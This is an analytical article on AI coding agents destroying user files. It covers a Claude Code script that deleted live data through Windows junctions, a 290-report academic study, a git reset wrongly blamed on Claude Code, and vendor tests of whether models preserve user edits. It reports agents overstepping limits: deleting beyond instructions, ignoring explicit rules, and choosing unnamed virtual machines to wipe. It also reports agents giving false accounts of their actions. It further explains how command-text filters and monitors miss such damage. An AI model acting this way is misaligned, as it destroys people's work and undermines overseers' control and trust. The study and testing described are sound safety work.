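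The accounts also differ on whether the script removed the junctions. Antipov writes that it didn't, but the log figures in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, include 614 junctions and 1,808 folders. The loss is the same either way, because removing a junction doesn't harm the folder it points to.

All these articles rely on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, though TechRadar quotes an archived copy. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The figures at least add up, and a Python script on Windows can easily go wrong in the way Craig described.

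### How a deletion passes through a junction

A junction is a folder that links to another folder on the same computer, so opening it shows the other folder's contents. Junctions are themselves directories, according to a comment in the source code of Bazel, a tool for building software, which creates an ordinary folder and then sets the link on it. Many programs don't distinguish junctions from ordinary folders. People often use junctions to avoid copying large amounts of data, which is presumably why Craig's mirror had so many.

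Suppose that the weather program runs on Windows and has a folder of past readings. The developer keeps a test mirror next to the project:

```
weather
    .git
    report.py
    data
        stations.csv
        2025
            january.csv
weather-mirror
    report.py      (a separate copy)
    data           (a junction to weather\data)
```

The disk holds only one `january.csv`, which has two paths, so deleting `weather-mirror\data\2025\january.csv` deletes the real file. A test that wrote to the mirror's `data` folder would also change the live readings, so a mirror like this doesn't fully protect the originals even if nobody deletes it.

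Craig's script was meant to avoid the links. According to Developpez.com, it went through the mirror using Python's `os.walk` with `followlinks=False`, which keeps `os.walk` out of linked folders. But `os.walk` recognises links with `os.path.islink()`, which looks only for symbolic links and so returns false for a junction. TechRadar adds that the script had some protection for junctions, but none for the folders below them.

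None of the articles reproduces the script. The following one is invented, but it has both flaws:

```
for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk("weather-mirror", followlinks=False):
    if os.path.isjunction(folder):
        continue
    for name in files:
        os.remove(os.path.join(folder, name))
```

Here `os.path.isjunction` correctly recognises a junction, and `continue` skips the files directly inside it. But `os.walk` still goes on to the subfolders.

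| Folder visited | Is it a junction? | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| `weather-mirror` | no | deletes the copy of `report.py`, as intended |
| `weather-mirror\data` | yes | skips `stations.csv` |
| `weather-mirror\data\2025` | no | deletes the live `january.csv` |

The folder `2025` is an ordinary folder, so the check gives the right answer and the script deletes the file anyway. Adding `subfolders.clear()` before `continue` would keep `os.walk` from going any further. Using `shutil.rmtree`, Python's standard function for deleting a folder, is simpler. Since Python 3.8, it has removed junctions without deleting the contents of the folders they point to.

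The agent probably didn't need to delete anything at that point. It could have renamed the old mirror, built the new one in its place and left the cleanup to Craig.

Programs written by people have had trouble with junctions too. In *Junction Point Loop Windows 7*, a user of BleachBit, which deletes unneeded files, reports that it followed a junction leading back to the folder containing the junction. The program kept listing the same files under longer and longer paths.

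### File names without contents

The script emptied the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders inside `.git`. The file `.git\index` survived and still listed 7,221 paths. This may be because of the flaw in the script, which skipped files directly inside a junction but deleted files in its subfolders. If one of the junctions led to `.git`, the script would have skipped the index and emptied the three folders.

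For each tracked file, the index records the path and the identifier of a blob, but the blob itself is in `.git\objects`. `git ls-files` can therefore print thousands of names using the index alone. `git restore report.py` gets the identifier from the index but then has to read the blob, so it fails if the blob is gone.

The identifier is a hash, a fixed-length number that git calculates from the file's contents, and the text can't practically be recovered from it. If the developer finds several old copies of a file elsewhere, `git hash-object` can calculate the identifier of each one. The copy whose identifier matches the one in the index is the version git last stored.

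Deleting `objects` caused nearly all the damage to the history. If the script had emptied only `refs` and `logs`, `git fsck` could still have found the commits. Without the objects, a surviving branch name or reflog entry would give only the identifier of a missing commit.

Damage to the index alone is much easier to repair. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes ten Claude Code sessions sharing one repository and its index file. A commit nobody had asked for then deleted 876 files, but the earlier commits still contained them.

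Reddit users suggested that Craig try recovery software or Windows' shadow copies, the snapshots behind its Previous Versions feature. It is unclear whether he tried either. Recovery software may recover only the files' names. The CyberSec Guru, a security website, describes another Claude Code loss in which recovery programs could read the names from the file system's main table, but the solid-state drive returned only zeros for their contents.

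### What a push would have saved

In the archived post, Craig admits to "not properly using GitHub or another method for immediate corrections" and adds that the project should have been "branching". New branches alone wouldn't have helped, because git keeps them in the same `.git` folder. A commenter quoted in the Developpez.com article compared a local-only repository to a backups folder inside the project. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) makes a similar point.

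Pushing would have saved the commits, but probably not most of the 48,218 files. The index listed 7,221 paths, so git was tracking at most 15% of the deleted files. Some of the others were git's own objects, which a fresh clone would have replaced. Git normally packs loose objects once about 7,000 have built up, so there were probably not many more than that. This leaves roughly 34,000 untracked or ignored files, which no push would have included.

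This estimate is rough, since nobody has published a list of the deleted files and git's automatic packing may not have run. Many of the 34,000 files may also have been easy to replace, such as installed packages or market data that Craig could download again. But pushing to GitHub, as is usually advised, would have protected only part of the project, while a backup on another disk would have protected all of it.

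### The user or the tool

The Reddit post drew more than 1,400 responses in five days. According to TechRadar, Reddit's summary bot reported a consensus that this was a "classic FAFO situation and a major skill issue", meaning Craig had taken a foolish risk and suffered the consequences. Commenters thought nobody should run an agent on a project of this size without a remote copy. One advised against letting programs run commands at all, which would rule out coding agents.

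claudenews (2026), in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, a pseudonymous commentary, agrees that Craig should have had a remote copy but finds the "skill issue" verdict too smug. Many developers wouldn't think about junctions unless one had already caused them trouble. The commentary argues that an agent should ask for clearer confirmation before destructive operations, and should refuse to touch folders that lead outside its workspace unless the user has allowed it.

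The critics are right about the backup. Craig could have made another copy at any time before the accident, and the lack of one made the loss possible. But it didn't cause the deletion, and the case for blaming Craig for that is much weaker. He had told the agent to leave the working files alone, and the agent wrote the faulty script itself during the task.

It isn't known whether Claude Code asked Craig for permission to run the script. By default it asks before running commands, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention over time. Close attention might not have helped much here, because the script had `followlinks=False` and some protection for junctions, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that its author had thought about links.

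The rule claudenews proposes would have stopped the deletion only if the live files were outside the agent's workspace. The folder Claude Code was running in isn't known. If it contained both the mirror and the live project, the junctions didn't lead out of the workspace. A harness that checks only the text of each command also wouldn't have detected the 55,550 deletions, because the command was just a request to run a Python script.

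If a sandbox had allowed the cleanup to change only the mirror, the operating system would have refused each deletion in the live folders. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows. The sandbox's lack of native Windows support is a stronger criticism of the tool than the mistake about junctions, which a human programmer could easily have made.

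Anthropic doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Craig's report, but it did respond to a different loss two weeks later. Lautier describes that loss in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*. Zac, an American who sells mortgages, let Claude Code work overnight with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. On the night of 6 October, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a faulty PowerShell command that deleted the contents of his C: drive. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that auto mode, released in March, would almost certainly have blocked the command. In this mode, a second model checks each action and is supposed to refuse destructive ones. Zac thought such protection should be in place as soon as the tool is installed.

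Cherny's answer is convincing for a command that wipes a whole drive, but less so for Craig's script. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the checking model at launch allowed local file operations in the working directory. It also judged each action from the conversation, without the results of earlier commands. Deleting an old test mirror would have looked like a normal part of the job. If the mirror's junctions appeared only in a folder listing, the checking model would have had no information about them.

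Zac had turned off every permission request and gone to bed, which was riskier than anything Craig is known to have done. He still recovered 98% of his files, because a storage device on his network copied the whole computer every evening. Bliźniuk (2026), in *Claude skasował cały dysk programisty. Anthropic ma dla niego jedną poradę*, also credits the backup with preventing a total loss. With a similar device, Craig would probably have lost no more than a day's work.

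## A study of 290 public reports, and one report that blamed the wrong program

The losses described so far became public one at a time, mostly through posts by the people affected. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems, collects and classifies 290 such reports. It also introduces YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The paper is the only systematic study of these reports so far, and the best source on how often the people who posted could get their files back.

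### The sample

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, which are public bug reports. The others are 31 social media posts, 25 posts on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other harnesses for 35. Zhong and colleagues left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and repeated reports of the same event.

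Only 158 of the 290 reports are incidents, meaning someone confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and the remaining 83 are weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated effect. The list includes a complaint that Codex on Windows asked for approval before every shell command, a problem that deletes no files.

The researchers first read 100 of the reports and worked out definitions for the labels. An agent then labelled all 290, so the researchers could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed the rest by hand and kept refining the definitions. This is a reasonable way to handle messy bug reports, but the paper doesn't say how often the agent and the researchers agreed. Some counts also changed between versions. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that the harness played a part in 226 reports in an earlier version and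 218 in the final one. None of the changes affects the main results.

The published list gives a one-line description and a link for each report, and the sample is uneven. Of the 97 Claude Code reports, 30 have GitHub issue numbers between 34,095 and 35,183, a narrow range in a tracker that had passed 35,000, so the sample is weak evidence of whether losses became more common over time. Five Copilot reports about deleted or emptied code have numbers between 14,016 and 14,021, and may well come from one person or one faulty release. Two other entries, a Reddit post and a security site's analysis, appear to describe the same event, in which Google's Antigravity wiped a D: drive with `rmdir /s /q`. Gupta's report about Gemini CLI, one of the best known, isn't on the list.

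### How much people got back

Zhong and colleagues recorded the effects of the 207 incidents and exploits. The percentages below leave out reports where the answer was unknown. The earlier version of the paper gives the number of reports for each row.

| | Reports with a known answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | 207 | wrote to files 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm was | 205 | inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
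| How the agent reacted | 152 | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | 201 | immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Recovery | 180 | easy 31%, substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

The last row corresponds to roughly 56 reports of easy recovery, 52 of recovery that took substantial effort, 31 of partial loss and 41 of total loss. About 72 people or companies, or 40% of those with a known outcome, therefore could not undo all of the harm. The outcome of another 27 reports is unknown. The share would be 35% if all 27 ended in full recovery and 48% if none did.

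The earlier version of the paper introduced this result with the words "most damage cannot be reversed", although 40% is less than half. The final version says that harm is "often permanent". The project's web page, YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, states that "40% of damage cannot be fully undone", but the figure is a percentage of reports, not of damage. A Codex user's loss of more than 370 gigabytes counts the same as the loss of a single file.

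The 40% also includes leaked secrets, which no commit or backup can make secret again. About 35 of the 207 reports are leaks, and only 27 reports have no known outcome, so at least 8 leaks must be among the 180 with a known outcome. The list doesn't give each report's labels, so the leaks can't be removed exactly. If every leak with a known outcome counted as unrecoverable, the unrecoverable share of the other reports would be between 26% (if all 35 leaks are among the 180) and 37% (if only 8 are). That range is probably a better estimate than 40% for lost and damaged files.

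Some labels may also be too pessimistic, because they depend on what the user knew when they posted. In one description, Claude Code ran `git stash drop` and "permanently" deleted three days of work. As in Razumovskiy's case, `git fsck` might still have found the stash. The user may have tried that and failed, but many people don't know the command exists.

Late discovery makes recovery harder, because snapshots and git's unreferenced blobs may be gone by then. About 20 users noticed the harm only later. In about 103 of the 152 reports where the agent's reaction is known, it gave no warning and continued as if nothing had happened.

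### Uncommitted work in the reports

The paper's example of a partial loss is work not yet committed to git. In that report, Claude Code was asked only to run a test, but it made a commit and several checkouts that destroyed a day's work.

Ten of the 290 descriptions mention uncommitted work, and four of those include the amount lost. Besides the lost day, a Codex user lost six hours of refactoring to `git reset`, although the project's instructions prohibited git commands. Gemini CLI destroyed 11.5 hours of work with `git clean` and `git reset --hard`. Claude Code discarded two days of work on infrastructure code with `git reset --hard origin/main`, in a folder where the user was running several instances.

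These gaps are much longer than the average time between commits in the recordings by Negara and colleagues, which was 50 minutes or less. The interval formula predicts part of the difference. People are also more likely to write a bug report about losing 11 hours of work than about losing 11 minutes. The four figures show that such gaps exist, but they are a poor estimate of the typical loss.

In two Claude Code reports, the agent deleted files from the project's main folder instead of a build folder, and the exact command affected whether a commit could restore them. In the first, `rm -rf *` ran in the wrong folder because the shell lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted the agent. The `*` normally doesn't match `.git`, so a recent commit would have been enough to restore the tracked files. The second deletion included `.git` and at least 76 commits that the user had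 not pushed, so only a push or a backup would have helped.

A commit in the project also wouldn't have helped with most of the harm outside it, which 42% of the reports describe. System files account for 15%, the user's own files for 14% and secrets for 13%. Excluding the reports about secrets, about a third of the rest involve files outside the project. In one case, Claude Cowork copied 110 legal documents that were stored in iCloud and had only empty placeholders on the disk. The copies were empty, and Claude Cowork then deleted the originals. Another report, at least six months older than Craig's accident, describes a similar one. Claude Code was removing extra working trees on Windows when it followed junctions into the user's profile folders and deleted them.

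### What Zhong and colleagues blame

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have more than one. They found that the model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. These figures include the 83 weaknesses, so 218 is not the number of losses that harnesses caused.

The most common problem with the model was an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). In 76 of these, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it was supposed to rename. In 50, it did more than the user wanted, as when a user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created and it deleted all the project's code. In 56 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. In half of those, the harness had shortened a long conversation and dropped the instruction from the model's context (the text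 it can take into account), so a better model couldn't have followed it either.

On the harness side, 77 reports involve shell commands that got around rules for the harness's own file tools, and 52 involve filters that check a command's text but not its effect. In the earlier version, Zhong and colleagues attributed 65% of all damage to shell commands. Such damage is harder to recover from because an editor's local history often misses changes made from a terminal. Another 130 reports involve fixed policies that were too strict or too permissive. For example, Codex and Cursor let the agent write anywhere in the project, and one Codex user lost unrelated uncommitted changes when the agent ran `git restore` to produce a "clean" pull request.

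In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approving them one by one. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because people who see hundreds of uninformative prompts eventually approve everything. That is plausible, though a collection of complaints can't show how many people read their prompts carefully and avoided a loss.

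### Why easy recoveries go missing

The study can't show how often agents destroy files, because nobody knows how many sessions there were in total. It also can't show which harness destroys files most often. Claude Code may have the most reports because it destroys more files, because it has more users, or because its users report problems on GitHub, where most of the sample comes from.

Less obviously, the recovery figures probably underrepresent small losses. If an agent runs `git restore .` five minutes after the developer's last commit, the developer retypes a few lines and carries on. Somebody who has lost a month's work is much more likely to post about it, if only to ask for help.

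An example shows how large the effect can be. Its losses and posting rates are made up, but the last column matches the study's percentages.

| Outcome | Losses | Chance that the user posts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy recovery | 3,100 | 1% | 31 |
| Recovery with substantial effort | 580 | 5% | 29 |
| Partial or total loss | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| All | 4,080 | | 100 |

Here, 400 of the 4,080 losses were unrecoverable, or just under 10%, but anyone who saw only the 100 reports would conclude that the share was 40%.

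In general, if p is the true unrecoverable share, a is the chance that someone with an unrecoverable loss posts about it, and b is the average chance for everyone else, then

share among reports = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Only the ratio of a to b matters. In the example, b is about 1.6%, so people with unrecoverable losses are about six times as likely to post. If everybody posted half as often, there would be 50 reports instead of 100, and 40% of them would still describe unrecoverable losses. Collecting more reports of the same kind therefore doesn't remove the bias. Surveying a random sample of users about their last loss would work better, even with a few hundred answers.

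Some groups could also bias the reports in the opposite direction. A person with no programming background who loses a folder may never find the issue tracker, and an employee may not be allowed to describe a loss at work. These effects are probably smaller than the bias from people who recovered everything in two minutes and didn't report it.

The 40% also needs an upward correction before it can be used to calculate losses per year. That calculation applies the chance of no recovery only to work that git and the remote couldn't restore, but many of the 56 easy recoveries needed only `git checkout`. If all 56 did, excluding them would raise the share to 72 out of 124, or 58%, before any allowance for leaks or for who chooses to post. Since this correction raises the figure and the other two lower it by unknown amounts, the study supports only the loose conclusion that unrecoverable losses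 are common among the cases people report.

### A reset every ten minutes

A collection of reports also depends on their writers identifying the right program. On 29 March 2026, mthwsjc_ reported on Hacker News that Claude Code was resetting a repository every ten minutes (*Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, 2026). The post linked to issue 40710 in Claude Code's GitHub tracker.

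Something really was resetting the repository. Every 600 seconds, it fetched the latest commits from the remote and ran `git reset --hard origin/main`, which makes the current branch and its tracked files match the remote's main branch. In the weather project, the first reset would erase the two hours of work in `report.py` and remove the staged edit from `config.py`. Each later reset could destroy at most ten minutes of new edits. `notes.md` and `.env` would normally survive, which matches the report's statement that untracked files were safe.

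In *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, Bob (2026) advised developers to commit everything immediately and claimed that the reset does nothing if they commit often. This is true only if they also push. `parser.py` is in a local commit that the remote doesn't have, so the reset would move the branch back and remove the file from disk. The commit would still be in the reflog, but a developer who trusted this advice might think it was lost.

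The evidence against Claude Code looked thorough. AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026) describes more than 95 reflog entries at exact intervals, such as 21:49:09, 21:59:09 and 22:09:09. Bob lists the rest:

- The user changed a tracked file, waited for the timer and watched the change disappear.
- A program that watches for file changes saw git's lock files appear at the moment of the reset.
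- The user found no separate git process around those times, and Claude Code seemed to be the only program using the repository.
- Claude Code's compiled program contained functions that fetch from a remote.

About ten hours after the post, a commenter on Hacker News quoted a correction from the issue's author: "this was a bug in a tool I built". The tool had been running on the same machine for testing. When its settings pointed to a local working folder, it reset that folder to match the remote repository each time it checked for updates.

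### Which program ran the command

Most of the evidence was sound, but it showed only that the resets happened and couldn't identify the program responsible. The reflog records when a branch moved, which git operation moved it, and the user's name and email address, which are the same whichever program runs git. The experiment with the changed file and the lock files couldn't identify the program either.

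The regular timing suggested a timer, because a model choosing its own commands would be very unlikely to run the same one within half a second of the same point every ten minutes. But the timer could have belonged to any program. A commenter named Jarred correctly said that Claude Code had no code to start this reset, but he wrongly thought the developer had probably used Claude Code's `/loop` command or asked Claude to set up a scheduled task.

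The main reason for suspecting Claude Code itself was that no git process appeared when the user checked the list of running processes every 0.1 seconds. One commenter objected that git commands can finish faster than that. If a reset takes 0.02 seconds, each one has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The objection is weaker for the fetch, which has to contact a server and usually takes longer. But a program can also do git's work through a built-in library, without starting git. Bob concluded that Claude Code was doing this. The developer's own tool could have done it just as easily, and a program that opens a folder briefly every ten minutes is easy to miss in a list of programs using that folder.

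The functions in the compiled program showed that Claude Code could fetch from a remote, but not that it was doing so every ten minutes.

A commenter in a later copy of the Hacker News thread pointed out that the simplest check was to close Claude Code for ten minutes and see whether the resets stopped. With the developer's tool still running, the resets would have continued, which would have immediately ruled out Claude Code as the cause. If they had stopped, the result would have been less conclusive, because a script started by Claude Code might have stopped with it.

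Other commenters suggested ways to catch the program in the act. One was to put a small script named `git` ahead of the real one in the list of folders where the shell looks for programs:

```
#!/bin/sh
echo "$(date) $(ps -o command= -p $PPID): git $*" >> "$HOME/git-calls.log"
exec /usr/bin/git "$@"
```

The second line logs the time, the program that called git and the git command it ran. The third runs the real git, so everything else works as before. The script misses programs that use a Git library or call git by its full path. Commenters also recommended `strace` and eBPF tools, but those are for Linux and the developer was using a Mac. On a Mac, the built-in `fs_usage` can show which process is writing to the `.git` folder, even if the process uses a library.

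Several commenters suspected that Claude had written the bug report. If so, the case resembles Gupta's, in which an AI-written analysis gave a detailed but wrong explanation of a real observation. In the quoted correction, the author doesn't say who wrote the original report.

### Why the story spread

The accusation was believable because agents do run `git reset --hard`. The two days of infrastructure work in Zhong and colleagues' list were lost this way, and another report on the list describes Claude Code running the command twice on startup. A day before issue 40710, the Cursor user in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* saw an evening's work disappear and blamed the editor.

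Some readers of the Hacker News thread described their own losses. One said Claude had more than once stashed uncommitted changes, made a bulk replacement that damaged too many files, run into conflicts when restoring the stash, and then run a hard reset. When `git stash pop` runs into conflicts, git keeps the stash, so the original edits should still be there after the reset unless someone drops the stash.

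Other readers assumed that the ten-minute reset affected everyone. Someone asked only later in the thread whether anybody had reproduced it. By then the issue had the label "has repro", meaning that someone had supplied steps to reproduce the problem, although these showed only that it happened on the author's machine. AIToolly wrote that the pattern confirmed a recurring task in Claude Code's "core logic". It told readers to look for the same ten-minute pattern in their own reflogs, but another program with a timer could leave that pattern too, and readers would then wrongly blame Claude Code. Neither AIToolly's article nor Bob's mentions the correction.

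Issue 40710 isn't one of the 290 reports. The highest Claude Code issue number on the list is 35,183, so the collection probably ended a little before 40710 was filed. But the study's rules exclude only duplicates and actions the user had asked for, so they might not have caught this mistake if the person who filed the issue had never found the real cause. In one report on the list, a user whose project files kept disappearing had five agents running and couldn't tell which one was deleting them.

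## Tests of whether models keep a user's edits

In 2025, a user complained that Codex restored every file they edited while it was working, but had no log to support the claim. OpenAI had noticed a similar pattern. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a report on a new model's safety tests, Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task. OpenAI did not say how much more likely, or why.

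Models may revert a user's edits partly because, in training, the model is usually the only one changing the files. If a file no longer matches what the model last wrote, something has probably gone wrong, and restoring a known version is sensible. On a developer's machine, the unfamiliar text may be two hours of somebody's work, which reverting could erase.

### A simulated user who gets in the way

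To train GPT-5.2-Codex to keep a user's edits, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's work during its tasks. The model received a reward if it did not revert those edits during the run.

In the weather project, the agent might be changing the output format of `report.py` when the simulated user rewrites a heading in the same function. The agent then finds text it has no record of writing. It can restore its own version, fit its changes around the new heading, or stop and ask. It would lose the reward only if it did the first. An agent that gave up at the first unfamiliar line would also get this reward, so the training presumably rewarded finishing the task as well.

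Codex CLI also gives the model written instructions on the subject, which are public because the tool is open source. The instructions for GPT-5-Codex warn that it may be in a "dirty git worktree" and tell it never to revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks. It should carefully read and work with changes in files it has recently worked on, and ignore changes in unrelated files. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop immediately and ask the user what to do.

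OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the same training as before, plus a new Codex CLI prompt with instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Asking makes the agent safer but less independent. A developer who edits files alongside the agent may have to answer a question every few minutes, and an agent working overnight has nobody to ask.

### The scores

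To check the training, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Higher scores are better. The GPT-5.3-Codex score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the latest scores come from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | December 2025 card | April 2026 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
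| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 0.73 |

These figures are weak evidence that the simulated user helped. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.01 more than the model before it, and OpenAI didn't publish a score for the same model trained without the simulated user. The big improvement came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which also had the new instructions.

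The instructions also make the later drop harder to interpret. OpenAI says it tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without it. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 still had the extra prompting when OpenAI retested it for the July card. If it did, the drop from 0.88 to 0.83 is between a model that had been told to be careful and one that hadn't.

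An agent that never touched a file would get a perfect score on this test. The July card therefore adds a stricter measure, which counts a run only if the model kept the protected edits and also did the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. If the scores are shares of runs, the two measures together give the following results for every 100 runs:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
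|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the edits and did the task correctly | 44 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| Kept the edits but failed the task | 44 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| Overwrote protected edits or data | 12 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

Sol matches GPT-5.5 on the combined measure, as OpenAI writes, but that measure treats a failed task and an overwritten edit as equally bad. For someone with uncommitted work, an overwritten edit is worse, because they can ask the agent to retry a failed task but may not be able to recover the edit. Sol did worse by that standard because it had five more overwrites per 100 runs and did not succeed more often.

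### Undoing only the agent's own changes

The April card includes a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run and leave the simulated user's work alone.

| Model | Reverted its own changes perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the main test but preserved the user's work only 8% of the time on this one. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve it in 43% of cases. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as a significant improvement on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It was much better at cleanly removing its own changes but only slightly better at protecting the user's.

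This task resembles several of the reported losses, such as when Antigravity ran `git checkout` to undo its own bad code. It is difficult because restoring a whole file, as Antigravity did, also removes the developer's edits. To undo only its own change to a function in `report.py`, the agent has to restore just the lines it changed. If the developer has since changed a line in the same function, the agent also has to decide what to do with that line.

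After a long session, the harness may have shortened the conversation and dropped the record of those edits. That may be why OpenAI used long runs for this test.

### Comparing one card with another

GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on the test of user edits in April and 0.88 in July. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from recent versions of older models and can differ from the scores it published before. For a different set of tests in the July card, OpenAI also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from outside a table are generally not comparable with those in it. The same probably applies to the test of user edits. In December, OpenAI described it as a test of preserving the user's changes, but by July the description also covered other data that OpenAI had planted for the agent to encounter.

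The safest comparisons are therefore within one column of the first table. The scores from top to bottom are not evidence of steady progress from 0.66 to 0.90 followed by a decline.

Even within a column, some of the differences may be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs. If it was 200 per model, the standard error of the difference between 0.88 and 0.83 would be

√((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 200) ≈ 0.035,

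and a gap of 0.05 could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs per model, the standard error would be about 0.016, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

OpenAI deliberately put edits where the agent was likely to overwrite them, so none of these scores is an everyday error rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.83, for example, doesn't mean that it destroys someone's edits in 17% of sessions. If such a conflict came up in 2% of real sessions (an invented figure) and Sol handled it as badly as in the test, it would overwrite edits in 0.34% of sessions.

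The test also covers only one kind of loss. In July 2026, Codex users reported that the agent had deleted their home directories, but it had been trying to remove a temporary folder. A model that is very careful with a user's edits could still make that mistake.

### Virtual machines the user had not named

OpenAI also checks new models for bad behaviour using real sessions between its own staff and coding agents. It cuts each session off at some point and has the new model continue from there, while another model simulates the responses of outside systems. An automatic monitor then rates the new model's actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

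In April, OpenAI used this method and found that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did, even though GPT-5.5 had the best score on the April test of user edits. Nearly all of the problems OpenAI found were minor, but an agent that mistakes a developer's edits for its own has no reason to protect them.

By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It attributed such behaviour partly to the model treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed, and suspected that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings also contributed.

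In one of its examples, a user had authorised Sol to delete three named remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It ended the programs running on them and forcibly removed git working trees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

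"Forcibly" may refer to the `--force` option of `git worktree remove`, Git's command for removing an extra working tree. Without that option, the command refuses to remove a tree that contains modified or untracked files. If Sol used that option, it overrode a check meant to protect uncommitted work. Commits made in those trees would have survived if the main repository was elsewhere or Sol left it alone. The published summary doesn't mention whether anyone recovered the uncommitted files.

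OpenAI has also used the user-edit tasks to test whether a monitor can detect the damage from the model's written reasoning alone. Detection was easier with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more openly.

### GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards included scores for keeping user edits in their sections on accidental data destruction. The model safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no such section, but it does report destructive actions in simulated workplace applications, such as email, sales and project management software. These tasks had ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI added the policy that tells deployed models when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 0.0%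 for both.

This is encouraging for office work, but it is weak evidence about `git restore`. The danger in those applications is deleting the wrong record, while `git restore` can erase the user's uncommitted changes even when the agent picks the right file.

The simulation of internal Codex use is closer to programming. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. This could explain its better behaviour, but the gap was about as large when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced such a suspicion. According to the card, Astra's written reasoning is also a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

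Sol's figure was 17% in a test full of planted edits and 0.135% on ordinary tasks. The second figure covers every kind of serious misbehaviour, so the true rate at which Sol overwrites people's edits could be well below 0.135%. It could also be higher, because the monitor may not count the loss of a few edited lines as serious.

### Claude Code sessions replayed from just before the damage

To test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic searched its staff's Claude Code sessions for destructive actions that nobody had explicitly permitted, such as forceful git operations, deleting files and stopping jobs. It cut each session off just before the destructive action, had the model being tested choose the next action, and asked another model to judge whether that choice was destructive.

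Anthropic took some of the sessions from Claude Opus 4.6 and others from versions of Mythos Preview. Using only the Opus sessions would have been unfair to Opus, because each ended in a mistake Opus had made. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in both sets, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the set.

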